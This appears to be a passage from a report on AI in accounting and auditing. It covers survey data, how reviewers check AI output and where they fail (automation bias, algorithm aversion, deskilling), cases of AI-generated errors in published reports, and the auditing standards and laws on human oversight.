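| Nobody can explain it | Logs, visible calculations, tests for bias | Choices that someone has to justify |
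| The system makes mistakes | More accurate models and longer track records | Rare tasks with too few cases to measure |
| Client data may leak | Approved tools, private systems, narrow permissions | The client's say over who sees the data |

Better models would directly reduce only the mistakes. Most of the other improvements depend on how companies build, buy and control the software around the model, and a company could make many of them now.

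Accountants' concern about AI seems to have grown even as the models improved, which suggests that mistakes are not their main worry. Umesh (2026), in *AI emerges as leading ethical concern for accountants, ACCA survey finds*, reports that 61% of the 1,178 respondents to ACCA's latest ethics survey, from 135 countries, named the use of AI as the leading ethical challenge, up from 32% in 2024. "Leading" probably means most often chosen, because the shares for AI, ethical leadership (43%) and ethical culture (39%) add up to more than 100%.

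The increase is less informative than it looks. WICPA's *Survey* (2024) reported at the time that 26% of respondents to the 2024 survey saw technology as an ethical concern. It would be odd for fewer people to name technology than AI, so the two figures probably come from different questions. Many more accountants also use AI now, and those who hadn't used it by 2024 had little reason to call it their profession's biggest ethical problem. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models will make these concerns disappear.

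The *Draft Statement to the Profession on Use of AI* (2026) from CCAB, a group of UK and Irish accountancy bodies, describes AI's ethical risks as "novel in scale, speed and opacity". Better models may increase the scale and speed of these risks, because companies will give the models more work and let them do it faster.

Relying on AI may also weaken auditors' independence. In the ACCA survey, 36% named independence as a foundation of trust in the profession, after strong ethical standards (46%) and transparency (38%), according to Middle East Events' *AI Ethical Concerns Nearly Double Among Finance Professionals, New ACCA Research Reveals* (2026). Suppose one model becomes so good that both the furniture maker and its auditors use it. If it overvalues the old factory when preparing the accounts, it may well make the same error when checking them, and the auditors will see two estimates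 that agree. An auditor who reached a view without the model could catch the error, even if the model is right more often than the auditor.

People sometimes decide in their own interest. Middle East Events reports that 53% of ACCA's respondents had witnessed unethical behaviour in the past three years. A director whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to prefer the 8% discount rate, which avoids the £1 million write-down. A model has no bonus, but the director can ask it several times, or reword the question, and keep the answer that suits. This is easier when the model's answers vary between runs, though even a consistent model will respond to a slanted question. A record of every request would help if someone other than the director read it.

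## How people check AI output and where checking fails

A reviewer can catch an AI tool's mistake only by comparing the output with something else, such as an invoice, a contract or their own estimate. People often skip this comparison because the output looks right or they are short of time, and some no longer know the work well enough to do it. Reviewers can also trust AI too little. In experiments, auditors have given the same evidence less weight when it came from AI than when it came from a person.

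### One invoice under review

Suppose an AI tool codes one of the furniture maker's £20,000 maintenance bills as an equipment purchase. The clerk who reviews the entry sees the supplier's name, the amount, the suggested account and a short explanation: "engineering supplier, large item". The clerk can open the invoice with one click.

A clerk who reads only the screen will probably approve the entry, because the supplier is an engineering company and the amount is large. One who opens the invoice will see "monthly servicing" and realise that the company hasn't bought anything. If the invoice says only "works as agreed", the clerk will have to find the contract or ring the factory manager.

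Clerks can't call the factory about every invoice, so they need a reason to look closely at a particular one. The company could require a check on every equipment entry above £10,000. A clerk might also wonder why the factory needs a new machine every month, but only if they remember last month's invoice. Crowe's *AI for ICFR*, a guide to AI in the controls over financial reporting, suggests sorting uses of AI into three risk tiers that set how much oversight and evidence each use needs. Fair value estimates and forecasts go in the highest tier, and objective tasks that are easy to verify go in the lowest. The tiers help a company decide where to assign reviewers, but clerks can't use them to choose which invoices to check.

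After changing the account to "repairs", the clerk should record the tool's suggestion, the correction and the reason, so the controller can look for earlier bills with the same mistake. A log that shows only that the clerk pressed "approve" at 14:02 doesn't show whether they opened the invoice. The controller depends on the clerk's check because they will probably sign off the month's figures without having seen the entry.

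COSO, the body behind a widely used framework for internal controls, sets a stricter standard for checking. According to BDO's *Artificial Intelligence*, COSO considers management to be relying on AI if it depends on the output without sufficiently redoing or independently validating the work. For example, managers are relying on AI if they approve its matches between journal entries and documents by looking only at the output, but not if they redo the matches and document their review. By this standard, the clerk who read only the screen had not validated anything. However, redoing every match would take up most of the time the AI saved.

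According to Thomson Reuters, everyone agrees that a "human in the loop" is important, but most firms haven't worked out where in a workflow they need human judgement, how the software should prompt for it, or who is accountable if no one provides it.

Reviewing a judgement is harder because there may be no document to check it against. ICAEW tested how three AI models would set materiality for an audit. One used 5% of profit before tax, in line with the international standard. Microsoft's Copilot used 0.75% of revenue, on the vague grounds that revenue was "stable and less susceptible to manipulation" than operating profit.

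For the furniture maker, the 5% method gives a materiality threshold of £200,000. If the company's revenue is £50 million, Copilot's method gives £375,000. The arithmetic is correct both times, so a reviewer who checked nothing else would accept either figure. But a year of misclassified maintenance bills overstates profit by £227,000, which is material under the 5% method but not under Copilot's. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to ask why Copilot used revenue.

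### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, but 24% rarely or never did. Only 13% said they "always" checked, although another 28% simply answered "yes". The respondents were members of the public, and some used AI only for entertainment. Accountants probably check more often, since some respondents said they checked because the output was for work or for a client.

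About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these people may not check output whose only errors are hard to spot. The £20,000 maintenance bill is an example, because it doesn't seem odd for an engineering company to sell equipment.

Other respondents checked at first but stopped once the tool seemed reliable. This is partly sensible, since a tool that has been right 500 times deserves more trust than a new one. But it can become automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Someone who has stopped checking also can't tell if the tool gets worse.

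ACCA and CA ANZ's scenario about a fictional company, in which an analyst blames a cold winter for the cost of faulty maintenance, also illustrates automation bias. The company's AI system, AutoClose, does 80% of the month-end work, and the accountants soon stop their spot checks because it displays "match confirmed". AutoClose misses an exchange-rate difference between two subsidiaries that is small enough to fall below its error threshold. A senior accountant approves the balance without looking at the currency conversion. The error recurs for several quarters and grows into a $2 million misstatement.

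The story is hypothetical, so it shows how automation bias could do damage but not how often it does. Even an alert accountant who noticed the difference in the first month might have ignored it, because it was immaterial then. The company also needed someone to add up the small differences from month to month.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. The analyst who accepted AutoClose's cold-winter explanation did this, and even a conscientious analyst could. If they looked up the weather and found that the winter had been cold, they would feel they had verified the explanation, but the winter would have been just as cold if the machines were the cause. A useful check must be able to give a different result if the explanation is wrong.

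ACCA and CA ANZ suggest asking the AI for alternative explanations when the user wants support for their own view. This is quick and often worthwhile, but the tool can't reliably suggest faulty maintenance, for example, without access to the maintenance records. In their checklist, they also advise treating specific names, dates, laws and web addresses as high-risk, and spending more time verifying the output than writing the prompt when factual accuracy matters.

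Deskilling is the loss of skill through lack of practice. When AutoClose's fictional users encounter a new type of revenue contract, the junior accountants can't interpret the accounting standard themselves, so they wait for the next AI update. Herman reports that ICAS also sees weaker training for junior staff as a risk. A reviewer who has never coded invoices may not know what a wrongly coded one looks like.

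Direct evidence of deskilling among accountants is harder to find. Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on a related problem in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, but the proposal contains no results. Auditors would either complete a task about loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it. Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who use AI will be less motivated afterwards because they feel less in control, learn less from experience and have less contact with colleagues. They also expect these auditors to show worse judgement on a later task. But short experiments like these can't measure the skills a trainee fails to build over three years.

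People can stay careful when they share work with software. *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance* describes an experiment in which accounting students stood in for inexperienced auditors. They performed significantly worse when they divided the work with a colleague than when they divided it with a technological tool or did it all themselves, apparently because they engaged less with the shared work. If the same is true of reviews, adding a second reviewer could make the first less careful. A company that wants two people to approve a payment might therefore give them different things to check, such as the invoice and the bank details.

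Finally, reviewers run out of time. Checking already takes about a quarter of the week for the finance teams in Datarails' survey. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents didn't check because they used AI to save time and saw checking as "an extra step". Time is probably shortest at month-end, when finance teams also have the most to gain from automation.

### Ten thousand invoices

Reviewing everything is not always safer than reviewing only what the software flags. In an invented example, an AI tool codes 10,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong. It flags 500 as uncertain, including 70 of the errors. A reviewer spends one minute on each invoice and normally catches 80% of the errors they see.

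| Review | Time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 invoices, reviewer catches 80% | 167 hours | 80 | 20 |
| All 10,000 invoices, reviewer catches 50% | 167 hours | 50 | 50 |
| Only the 500 flagged invoices, reviewer catches 80% | 8 hours | 56 | 44 |

The full review is better as long as the reviewer stays alert. But it takes 167 hours, more than four weeks of full-time work, and only one invoice in 100 is wrong. If tedium reduces the catch rate below 56%, the full review leaves more errors than reviewing only the flagged invoices. At a 50% catch rate, for example, it leaves 50 errors.

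Boredom should be less of a problem with the flagged invoices, because the reviewer keeps finding errors (about one in seven is wrong) and the work takes only a day.

Even when the reviewer is alert, the full review may not be worth the money. It takes about 158 more hours and catches 24 more errors, or one for every 6.6 extra hours. At £30 an hour, each extra error costs nearly £200 to find. That is too much for a miscoded invoice that would cost £40 to correct later, but it may be worthwhile if some of the errors are payments to a fraudster.

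The comparison also depends heavily on how many of the errors the tool flags. If it flagged only 40 of the 100, the reviewer would catch 32 and miss 68, which is worse than the bored reviewer who read everything.

A random sample of the unflagged invoices could reveal this. In the original example, a sample of 600 of the 9,500 unflagged invoices would take ten hours to review and contain about two errors. Correcting those two would make little difference to the total, but if both were maintenance bills from the same supplier coded as equipment, the clerk could search for every bill from that supplier and perhaps find most of the other errors.

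### When auditors trust AI too little

People can also give AI output too little weight. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that when evidence from their own firm contradicted a client's estimate, auditors proposed smaller corrections if the evidence came from an AI system instead of a human specialist. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a computer.

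The study's earlier working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the task given to 170 audit seniors at the four largest accounting firms, who had an average of four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. The bank had to estimate how much it would lose on loans that borrowers didn't repay, which depended partly on the value of the property securing the loans. The audit firm's calculations suggested that the bank had underestimated its losses and overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm had looked at three property price indices, while the bank had looked at only the two most favourable to it.

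The researchers told some participants that the firm's figures came from its valuation specialists, and others that they came from its AI system. The reports were otherwise identical, and all participants were told that the firm approved of the source. The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued the property by applying market data systematically or by relying on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts, but kept the bank's figures the same. The participants then proposed a correction to the bank's accounts.

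| How the bank valued the property | Average correction, evidence from AI | Average correction, evidence from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic process | $11.2 million | $19.8 million |
| Staff judgement | $19.9 million | $22.1 million |

When the client bank's process looked systematic, auditors proposed 40% of the possible $28 million correction if the evidence came from AI, and 71% if it came from a person. When the bank had relied on staff judgement, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So auditors gave AI evidence less weight when the bank's process looked systematic, rather than dismissing AI in general. But even a systematic process can start from data the bank has picked to suit itself.

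The result didn't change after allowing for two possible explanations. Participants thought the bank's managers would be harder to convince with AI evidence, and they had greater doubts about the AI system's expertise.

The evidence that AI's effect depended on the bank's process was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly. Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so many may have been reacting to something unfamiliar. Auditors who now use AI every day might respond differently.

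If auditors discount AI because they have no control over it, letting them contribute to its work might make them rely on it more. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) studied this for fair value estimates, which put a current price on an asset. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026), the effect depended on the auditor's "external locus of control", the extent to which someone believes that outside forces determine what happens to them. Adding a box for the auditor's own assumptions would therefore affect some auditors' reliance more than others'.

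Other experiments suggest that presentation and self-confidence also matter. In a study by Jenny Ulla and Benjamin Commerford, the way a firm described its AI's ability to adapt influenced how much people relied on it (Gies College of Business, 2025). In another experiment, experienced auditors wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills, then judged a client's aggressive discount rate (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). A valuation specialist gave them the same advice in every version of the experiment, but relied on AI more in some versions than in others. Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports that self-affirmation, a reminder of one's own strengths, helped auditors use AI-supported advice. Such reminders and new descriptions of the software do not improve the evidence, so an audit firm that used them to increase reliance could also increase reliance on wrong advice.

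The clients themselves may be less averse to AI. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which company managers considered an auditor's evidence about the value of a patent. At companies that used AI, managers accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's when the evidence came from AI instead of a person, a difference of just over $1 million. Managers at companies less experienced with AI trusted it almost as much as a person. The researchers didn't randomly assign which companies used AI, so experience with it may not explain why the two groups of managers differed.

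Smith (2026), in *Wharton Study*, reports that 1,372 participants in an experiment at the Wharton business school followed incorrect AI suggestions 79.8% of the time, and that AI raised their confidence by 11.7% even when it was wrong. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so the figures need checking against the original paper. The participants also weren't necessarily professionals judging work in their own field.

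People therefore rely on AI both too little and too much, and the same accountant could do both on the same day. They seem more likely to reject AI when it contradicts someone who has a plausible case, as the bank did, and more likely to accept it when it gives the first or only answer and checking would take effort. The experiments used different people, tasks and types of AI, so this is only a reasonable guess. If it is right, a general instruction to "be sceptical of AI" could backfire by encouraging auditors to ignore AI output that correctly contradicts the client.

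### Mistakes that got through

In May 2026, the reporting software company Workiva surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives (*One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 2026). Among the executives, 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or outsiders. Yet 45% were very confident, and 39% somewhat confident, in the accuracy of AI output in annual reports, even without human review.

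Workiva's description of this as a gap between belief and evidence is only partly fair. If everyone answered both questions, at least 10% of the executives were both confident in AI's accuracy and aware of an error that had got through. But someone who is "somewhat confident" doesn't expect perfection. The published results also omit the number and size of the errors, so a wrong date in a board paper may count the same as a £1 million misstatement.

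The 26% could also be too low, because it includes only errors that an internal audit found. A company that never audits its AI output would have no errors to report, and would look better than a company that audits it thoroughly.

FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 76% of practitioners, who are closer to the work, were at least somewhat confident, compared with 84% of executives. Yet only 11% of executives considered their data good enough for AI. Junko Swain, Workiva's chief accounting officer, suggested that executives may be confident about AI in general but less so about their own organisation. Among investors, 89% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures, and 47% were actively looking for errors.

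Gaetano describes a similar contrast among AI governance professionals surveyed by the audit firm Schellman. Of these, 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit, while 65% said their organisation had experienced an AI incident or near-miss in the past two years. A near-miss can be a good sign, though, because it may mean somebody caught the error in time.

Mistakes from unchecked output are common outside finance as well. A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Leodex's *KPMG*, 56% reported making mistakes because they had relied on AI output without verifying it. The figure counts people who had ever made such a mistake and doesn't measure how often they made one or how serious the consequences were.

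The best-known case involving an accounting firm came from its consulting business. In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government about a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of generative AI, and agreed to refund part of the fee. The government department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

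A false reference is one of the easiest AI errors to catch, because anyone can search for the title, but a reader who finds the argument convincing has little reason to look up the footnotes. Rudge became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book that Rudge had never heard of. A reviewer who didn't know the colleague's work would have needed a rule to check every reference.

EY also withdrew a report after researchers found AI hallucinations in it, according to MY-CPE, which recommends mandatory citation checks and documented approval. In both cases, people outside the firm found the errors after publication. A cash forecast read by only five managers wouldn't get that outside scrutiny, so an AI error in it could go unnoticed until the company runs short of cash.

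### Making the reviewer decide first

Huang and colleagues propose a four-stage review procedure intended to prevent several of these failures. The furniture maker could use it to choose a discount rate for its old factory.

First, the accountant records an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level. The software hides the AI's answer until then. Suppose the accountant chooses 10%, which means a £1 million write-down. The AI then gives its own estimate, perhaps 8%, with a link to the source of each claim and a list of missing information and unsettled assumptions. Next, the accountant rates their agreement with the AI from 1 to 7 and notes any evidence that only one of them used and where their reasoning differs. For example, the AI's data might not show that the company's biggest customer is leaving. Finally, the accountant signs a record containing both estimates, the rating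 and notes, and the conclusion.

The first stage is meant to prevent anchoring. An accountant who saw the AI's 8% first might consider it a little low and settle on 8.5%, which would reduce the write-down to about £120,000. An accountant who had already recorded 10% would need a reason to change it.

However, the accountant's first estimate may be wrong, and once they have committed to it, they may defend it against good advice. The experiments on algorithm aversion make this a serious concern. Reviewers could also fill in the answers as a formality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these risks but have not tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgement. The study they outline couldn't show whether making an initial estimate helps, because every participant would make one.

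In a test of part of the technology, a search program looked for 18 figures in 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports. It ranked the correct page first for 13 figures and among the top three for all 18. This would save a reviewer time, but somebody still has to read the page and confirm that the figure matches the AI's description. For instance, a bank's report may give the same kind of loan loss for two different years.

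Huang and colleagues also list five conditions that a company should meet before it even considers letting AI take the lead on a task:

- The company has fixed the important assumptions and the standard for an acceptable result.
- The AI has authorised access to the sources, and there is a list of the evidence that matters.
- The specific version of the tool has passed the company's own tests.
- Someone can independently check the important source links and calculations.
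- A named reviewer can resolve exceptions.

If the company doesn't know whether it meets a condition, it should assume that it doesn't. The third condition would be hard to meet, because the company would have to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changed the model. Choosing the factory's discount rate would fail the first condition, because the rate is the assumption in dispute. Dividing the factory's expected income by an agreed rate could meet all five, but a spreadsheet formula would do that just as well.

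In one of their examples, a lender has loans of 1,000,000 and assumes that 3% will default and that it will lose 40% of the money on those, giving an expected loss of 12,000. The reviewer records that figure but doesn't conclude how much the lender should set aside, because nobody has established whether the assumptions suit these loans. With software that offers only "approve" and "reject", the reviewer would have to either endorse the assumptions or discard a correct calculation.

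The procedure is designed for important judgements and would be far too slow for routine work. Even five extra minutes on each of 10,000 invoices would add up to 833 hours, five times as long as the full review.

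## What auditing standards and the law require of the person in charge

Accountants want a named person to answer for work done with AI. Auditors and the executives who sign company accounts already have that duty. Many accountants also want someone to validate every important AI output, but auditing standards and the main laws mostly leave the amount of checking to judgement. The rules also require things the surveys seldom mention, such as suitable tools, competent reviewers and evidence that controls work.

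| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISQM 1 | Audit firms | Yes | A system for managing quality, including the firm's technology |
| ISA 220 (Revised) | Engagement partners | Yes | Enough involvement to take responsibility for the audit |
| FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI | UK audit firms | No | Appropriate confidence in AI output |
| IESBA code of ethics | Accountants in practice and in companies | Yes, where a regulator or institute has adopted it | A decision on whether AI output suits its purpose |
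| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executives and CFOs of companies listed in the US | Yes | Certified reports and working controls |
| EU AI Act's oversight rules | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | From December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring | People who can understand, override and stop the system |

### The audit firm and the engagement partner

ISQM 1, the international standard for audit firms, requires each firm to run a system for managing quality, in which it sets objectives, identifies what could stop it from meeting them, responds to those risks and monitors whether the responses work. IFIAR, a forum of audit regulators from 56 jurisdictions, states in *Use of technology in audits* (2025) that firms must have policies or procedures to ensure that their tools, including AI, work as intended and produce reliable output.

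ISA 220 (Revised) gives the engagement partner overall responsibility for the quality of each audit. The partner must be involved enough throughout to judge whether the team's conclusions are sound, and can assign tasks to others but keeps the responsibility. Before signing, the partner must review the records of significant matters and judgements and be satisfied that the evidence supports the audit report, but doesn't have to read every working paper.

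Auditing standards treat people and software differently. If a trainee extracts the rent from 60 leases, a more experienced colleague has to review the work. Under ISA 220, an AI tool that extracts the same figures is a resource rather than a member of the team, so the partner has to consider whether it suits the task. A firm that replaces the trainee with the tool can't simply rely on the usual review and must design a way to check the output.

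### The FRC's guidance on AI in audits

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance mainly for the central teams that develop AI tools and audit methods at UK firms. Eight audit firms had representatives in the working group behind it, and the FRC says the guidance codifies good practice it had already seen.

As the FRC uses the term, a "human in the loop" may step in only occasionally. With a chatbot, the person prompts each action and reviews it "as appropriate". With an agent, the person may set the goal and review the work only at chosen control points. An auditor who gives an agent a task on Monday and approves two intermediate results by Friday would still be in the loop, even if the agent took 5,000 steps in between.

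The guidance covers three risks to audit quality. One is deficient output, where a tool invents, omits or distorts information, reasons badly or contradicts itself. Poor instructions can also cause deficient output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool assesses a company's controls one by one, but nobody has asked it to look for weaknesses they share, so its overall assessment may be too favourable.

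An auditor may also misuse good output. Suppose a tool correctly summarises any leases it finds in a set of contracts. An auditor who thinks the summary covers the contracts in full may miss a clause that commits the company to cleaning up a site.

A firm's audit method may breach auditing standards, for instance by treating AI results as stronger evidence than they are. A tool that examines every transaction can still provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor who traces it to the paperwork.

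Checking every output would catch many deficient ones, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who misunderstands what the output is for, or fix a method that leads to too strong a conclusion from accurate results. The FRC lists human review as one of four kinds of mitigation, along with system design, certification (testing and approving a tool for a particular use), and staff education and governance.

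Firms can rely more on testing and training and less on human review, or the reverse. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be enough. A fuller review may be appropriate when auditors write their own prompts, because central tests are then a poorer guide to the results. The reviewer must be competent to recognise a mistake, and may need to form an independent view of at least part of the work. For example, an auditor could identify the main risks in a client's accounts and compare them with the AI's list.

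The FRC leaves the extent of review to professional judgement, but most respondents in Caseware's survey wanted validation every time AI supports a professional judgement.

### Choosing which contracts to test

The FRC illustrates this with a hypothetical AI tool that helps an auditor test revenue. The auditor normally tests a sample of sales contracts, often choosing those that seem most likely to contain a mistake. The tool reads all the contracts and selects the sample.

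Suppose the furniture maker has 400 sales contracts. The tool first splits them into numbered sections, so it can cite its sources. A language model then looks for signs of risk. Some are easy to identify, such as a bonus, a refund clause or an unusually long term. Others need interpretation, such as whether installing the furniture is a separate service from selling it, which could change when the company should record the revenue. The model assesses each of these using a prompt that specialists wrote. Ordinary software adds up the scores, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold.

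A contract to furnish a hotel might score three points for installation and two for a refund clause, which puts it above a threshold of four. But if the contract calls the refund a "cancellation credit" and the model misses it, the score is only three and the contract drops out of the sample.

Nobody is likely to notice, because the hypothetical firm doesn't require auditors to check how each contract was classified. They only have to review whether the results fit what they know about the client. If the tool selected 40 contracts with small shops and none with hotels, an auditor who knew that hotels negotiate special terms should ask why. The tool also refers cases to the auditor when it can't determine how to apply the criteria.

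The firm relies mostly on tests run beforehand. These cover contracts from different sectors, contracts that use different terms for the same thing, and some that are deliberately ambiguous. The FRC considers the results a good proxy for how well the tool will perform in real audits. That is reasonable if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts and the model hasn't changed, but Suzuki found that a model could give the same verdict all day and a different one the next. The FRC recommends controlling updates and suggests that firms may recertify a tool after a material change.

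Even a tool that misses errors can improve the audit. Suppose revenue is wrong in ten of the 400 contracts and the auditor has time to test 40. A random sample would include one of the ten on average. If the tool's sample includes six, the auditor can find six times as many errors, even though the tool missed four. An experienced auditor choosing by hand would probably do better than a random sample, so the firm should compare the tool with that auditor. The FRC explicitly allows a firm to tolerate a higher risk of deficient output if the AI procedure reduces the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion.

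The review is much stricter in the FRC's other example, where a tool summarises board minutes. The firm requires the auditor to read the minutes as well, because it doubts that current models are consistently good enough to allow a lighter review. The workload may also matter, since an auditor can read 90 pages of minutes in an afternoon, while 400 contracts might take weeks. Models have improved since March, so a firm that repeated its tests might now accept a lighter review.

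### International guidance still to come

In June 2025, the IAASB began studying how firms apply ISQM 1 and ISA 220 to technologies such as AI, according to its *Technology Quality Management Workstream*. Participants at its roundtables called human oversight non-negotiable and wanted regulators in different countries to interpret the standards more consistently.

In December 2025 the IAASB chose to write non-authoritative guidance, which explains existing requirements without adding new ones. It gave speed as one reason, and said it could update the guidance as the technology changed. However, firms are free to ignore the guidance, and an inspector who objects to how a firm supervises its AI still has to show that the firm breached the standards themselves.

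On 11 November 2026 the IAASB published the introduction to its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* and the first of four guides. Guide 1 defines an AI-enabled tool, describes its life cycle, and explains the responsibilities of firms and audit teams and how to assess the risks. Guide 3, on using and overseeing AI in individual audits, should follow in April or May 2027 and is the most likely to address how much an auditor should check.

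The IAASB is also proposing to revise three binding standards, as Cohn (2026) reported in August in *IAASB proposes to revise audit standards for new tech risks*. These are ISA 330, on how auditors respond to risks; ISA 500, on audit evidence; and ISA 520, on analytical procedures such as comparing this year's margins with last year's. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* explains that the proposals address auditors' use of automated tools.

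### What audit regulators expect

IFIAR's position is closer to the survey answers. In its 2025 report, it calls for audits to remain "fundamentally human-led", with AI assisting auditors' decisions but not replacing them, and for firms to train auditors to evaluate all AI output critically. It doesn't rule out letting AI make judgements without a person, but it asks firms to assess such uses carefully and to consult regulators before adopting them widely.

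Inspections suggest that auditors often misuse automated tools. In 2024, 31% of IFIAR's members reported that auditors hadn't used such a tool as intended, compared with 29% a year earlier. The most frequent problems included how auditors interpreted results and how extensively they tested unusual items. Most of the tools probably did conventional data analysis, since inspectors had seen little generative AI by then. But the mistakes were in the human part of the work, so having a person in the loop didn't prevent them.

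A Japanese summary of the next report, IFIAR's *監査におけるテクノロジーの活用* (2026), repeats that auditors should control the technology and stay responsible for their judgements. Many participants at IFIAR's annual meeting in Paris in April 2026 also said that the auditor should make the final judgement and bear final responsibility, according to Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026).

The PCAOB, which regulates audits of companies listed in the United States, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the team. In 2024 it amended its standards to cover "technology-assisted analysis" of electronic data, for financial years starting on or after 15 December 2025. When auditors use software to pick out items for investigation, they must consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a weak control or a risk the audit plan missed. They must also decide separately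 whether the remaining items need testing. The amendments concern data analysis in general and don't specify how thoroughly auditors must check a language model's answers.

The American Institute of CPAs, which sets standards for audits of private companies in the US, published a practice aid on AI in October 2026. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other departments. At the furniture maker, auditors who did this could learn that an AI forecast from the planning team had reduced the old factory's write-down.

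### The ethics code also covers company accountants

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code that many national institutes apply to their members. The code covers accountants in companies as well as auditors, so a controller who belongs to one of these institutes has personal duties when using AI.

Revisions to the code, in effect since December 2024, require accountants to determine whether a technology's output is appropriate for the intended purpose before they use it. They should consider how heavily they will rely on the output, whether someone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether they or an expert they can consult can understand and explain the technology. The code also warns about automation bias and says accountants must not let undue reliance on technology compromise their judgement.

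If an AI tool drafts a reminder to a customer, the controller can probably decide quickly whether to rely on it. A proposed discount rate for the old factory needs much more thought because so much depends on it. The code doesn't prescribe a fixed amount of checking in either case. It is also less strict than the position of the 49% of ACCA and CA ANZ respondents who would decline analytics tools whose decisions nobody can fully explain, because explainability is only one of the factors the code requires accountants to consider.

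Accountants must also be competent to do the work they take on. In a presentation, IESBA (2026) calls it an open challenge to define "sufficient understanding" when AI exceeds the comprehension of most people in the market. It would be more practical to expect accountants to know which tasks the tool does badly and how to test its answers than to understand how the model works internally, which almost nobody could do. In July, IESBA staff published further material on the ethics of AI and other technologies (Cohn, 2026, *IESBA reports on ethics for accountants using new tech*).

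The code's rules on independence apply to AI too. If an audit firm sold the furniture maker a forecasting tool and later had to judge whether the company's forecasts were reasonable, it would in effect be assessing its own product. A partner's careful review wouldn't remove that conflict. The FRC has also published guidance on this subject (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

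### Executives who certify the accounts

In the United States, section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and CFO of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. Each states that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have evaluated them.

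Suppose the furniture maker were listed in New York when its AI tool recorded £240,000 of maintenance bills as equipment. If the CFO didn't know about the error, the error alone wouldn't make the statement about their knowledge false. But the CFO would also have certified that they had evaluated the controls, and that would be much harder to defend if nobody had ever tested the tool or reviewed the pattern of its entries.

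An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

Section 404 of the same act requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and regulations require it to keep documents that support the assessment. The law doesn't require the CFO to approve each entry, but a listed American company that used an undocumented threshold for human approval as a key control would struggle to show that the control worked. Nearly half of the respondents in the Medius survey had not formally documented their thresholds.

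The directors of the British furniture maker have a simpler duty. Under the Companies Act 2006, they must not approve the accounts unless they are satisfied that these give a true and fair view. A director commits an offence if they know the accounts don't comply with the act, or are reckless about whether they do, and fail to take reasonable steps to correct them. Relying on a well-tested AI tool is unlikely to be reckless, but ignoring repeated warnings that the tool miscodes invoices might be.

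### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who can see that a credit decision is wrong but has no permission to change it would not meet that standard.

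The act doesn't require a person to approve every output of a high-risk system. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, such as their face, and this rule has exceptions.

Most finance work, including coding invoices, forecasting cash, valuing a factory and detecting financial fraud, is outside the act's high-risk category. The category does include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and some uses in personnel management, such as deciding on promotions or monitoring employees' performance.

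The rule on creditworthiness covers "natural persons", so it can treat similar customers differently. If an AI tool cut the credit limits of 40 small shops in France, all for the same reasons, the rule would probably apply to shops owned by sole traders but not to limited companies. Accountants might be less likely to draw the line there, since a small family company could suffer just as much.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

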